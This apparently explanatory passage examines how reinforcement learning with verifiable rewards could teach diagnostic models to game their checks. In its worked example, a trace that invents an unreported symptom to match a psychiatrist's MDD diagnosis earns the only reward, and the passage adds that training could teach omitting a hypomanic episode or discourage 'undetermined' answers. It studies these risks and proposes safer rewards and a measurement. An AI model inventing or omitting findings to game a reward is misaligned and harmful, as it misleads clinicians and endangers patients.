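Suppose a training case describes a patient with four depressive symptoms whose psychiatrist diagnosed MDD anyway, as DSM-5 sometimes allows. The reward is 1 if the model's diagnosis matches the psychiatrist's and its trace passes the rule check, and 0 otherwise. The model writes four traces. Three list the four symptoms correctly and get 0, whether they conclude "MDD", which fails the rule check, or "criteria not met", which doesn't match the psychiatrist's diagnosis. The fourth adds excessive guilt, which the patient never reported, concludes "MDD", and gets 1.

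The group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the false trace has an advantage of 1.73 and each accurate trace has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the model more likely to invent the symptom. The program cannot detect the invention because it reads only the findings in the trace. The same training could teach a model to leave out a past hypomanic episode when the reference diagnosis is MDD.

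This danger is an inference from how the rewards work. The published results for EMAD, MIND and MentalSeek-Dx don't show whether reinforcement learning made invented findings more or less common. Li and colleagues leave MIND's robustness to biased reasoning rewards to future work. EMAD's biomarker rule is probably harder to exploit than a depression rule, because the report can be compared with a laboratory value.

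*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related side effect in models trained with automatic checks on mathematics, code and question answering. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy was modest on those that only it attempted.

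After reasoning training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 63 questions unanswered, down from 2,492, but it was no more accurate on the shared questions. Another version, trained only on example traces, left 76 unanswered, so automatic rewards were not the only cause of the drop. Tu and colleagues still consider such training effective for tasks with checkable answers, although some reported gains shrink when both models get the same number of attempts. In psychiatry, rewarding only definite diagnoses could similarly discourage a model from answering that nobody has asked about mania.

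A safer reward would check each finding against the patient's record before running the rules, and would give full credit for "not met" or "undetermined" when the record supports that answer. To measure the remaining risk, researchers could give the model records of patients with exactly four symptoms, both before and after training, and count how often its traces include a fifth.
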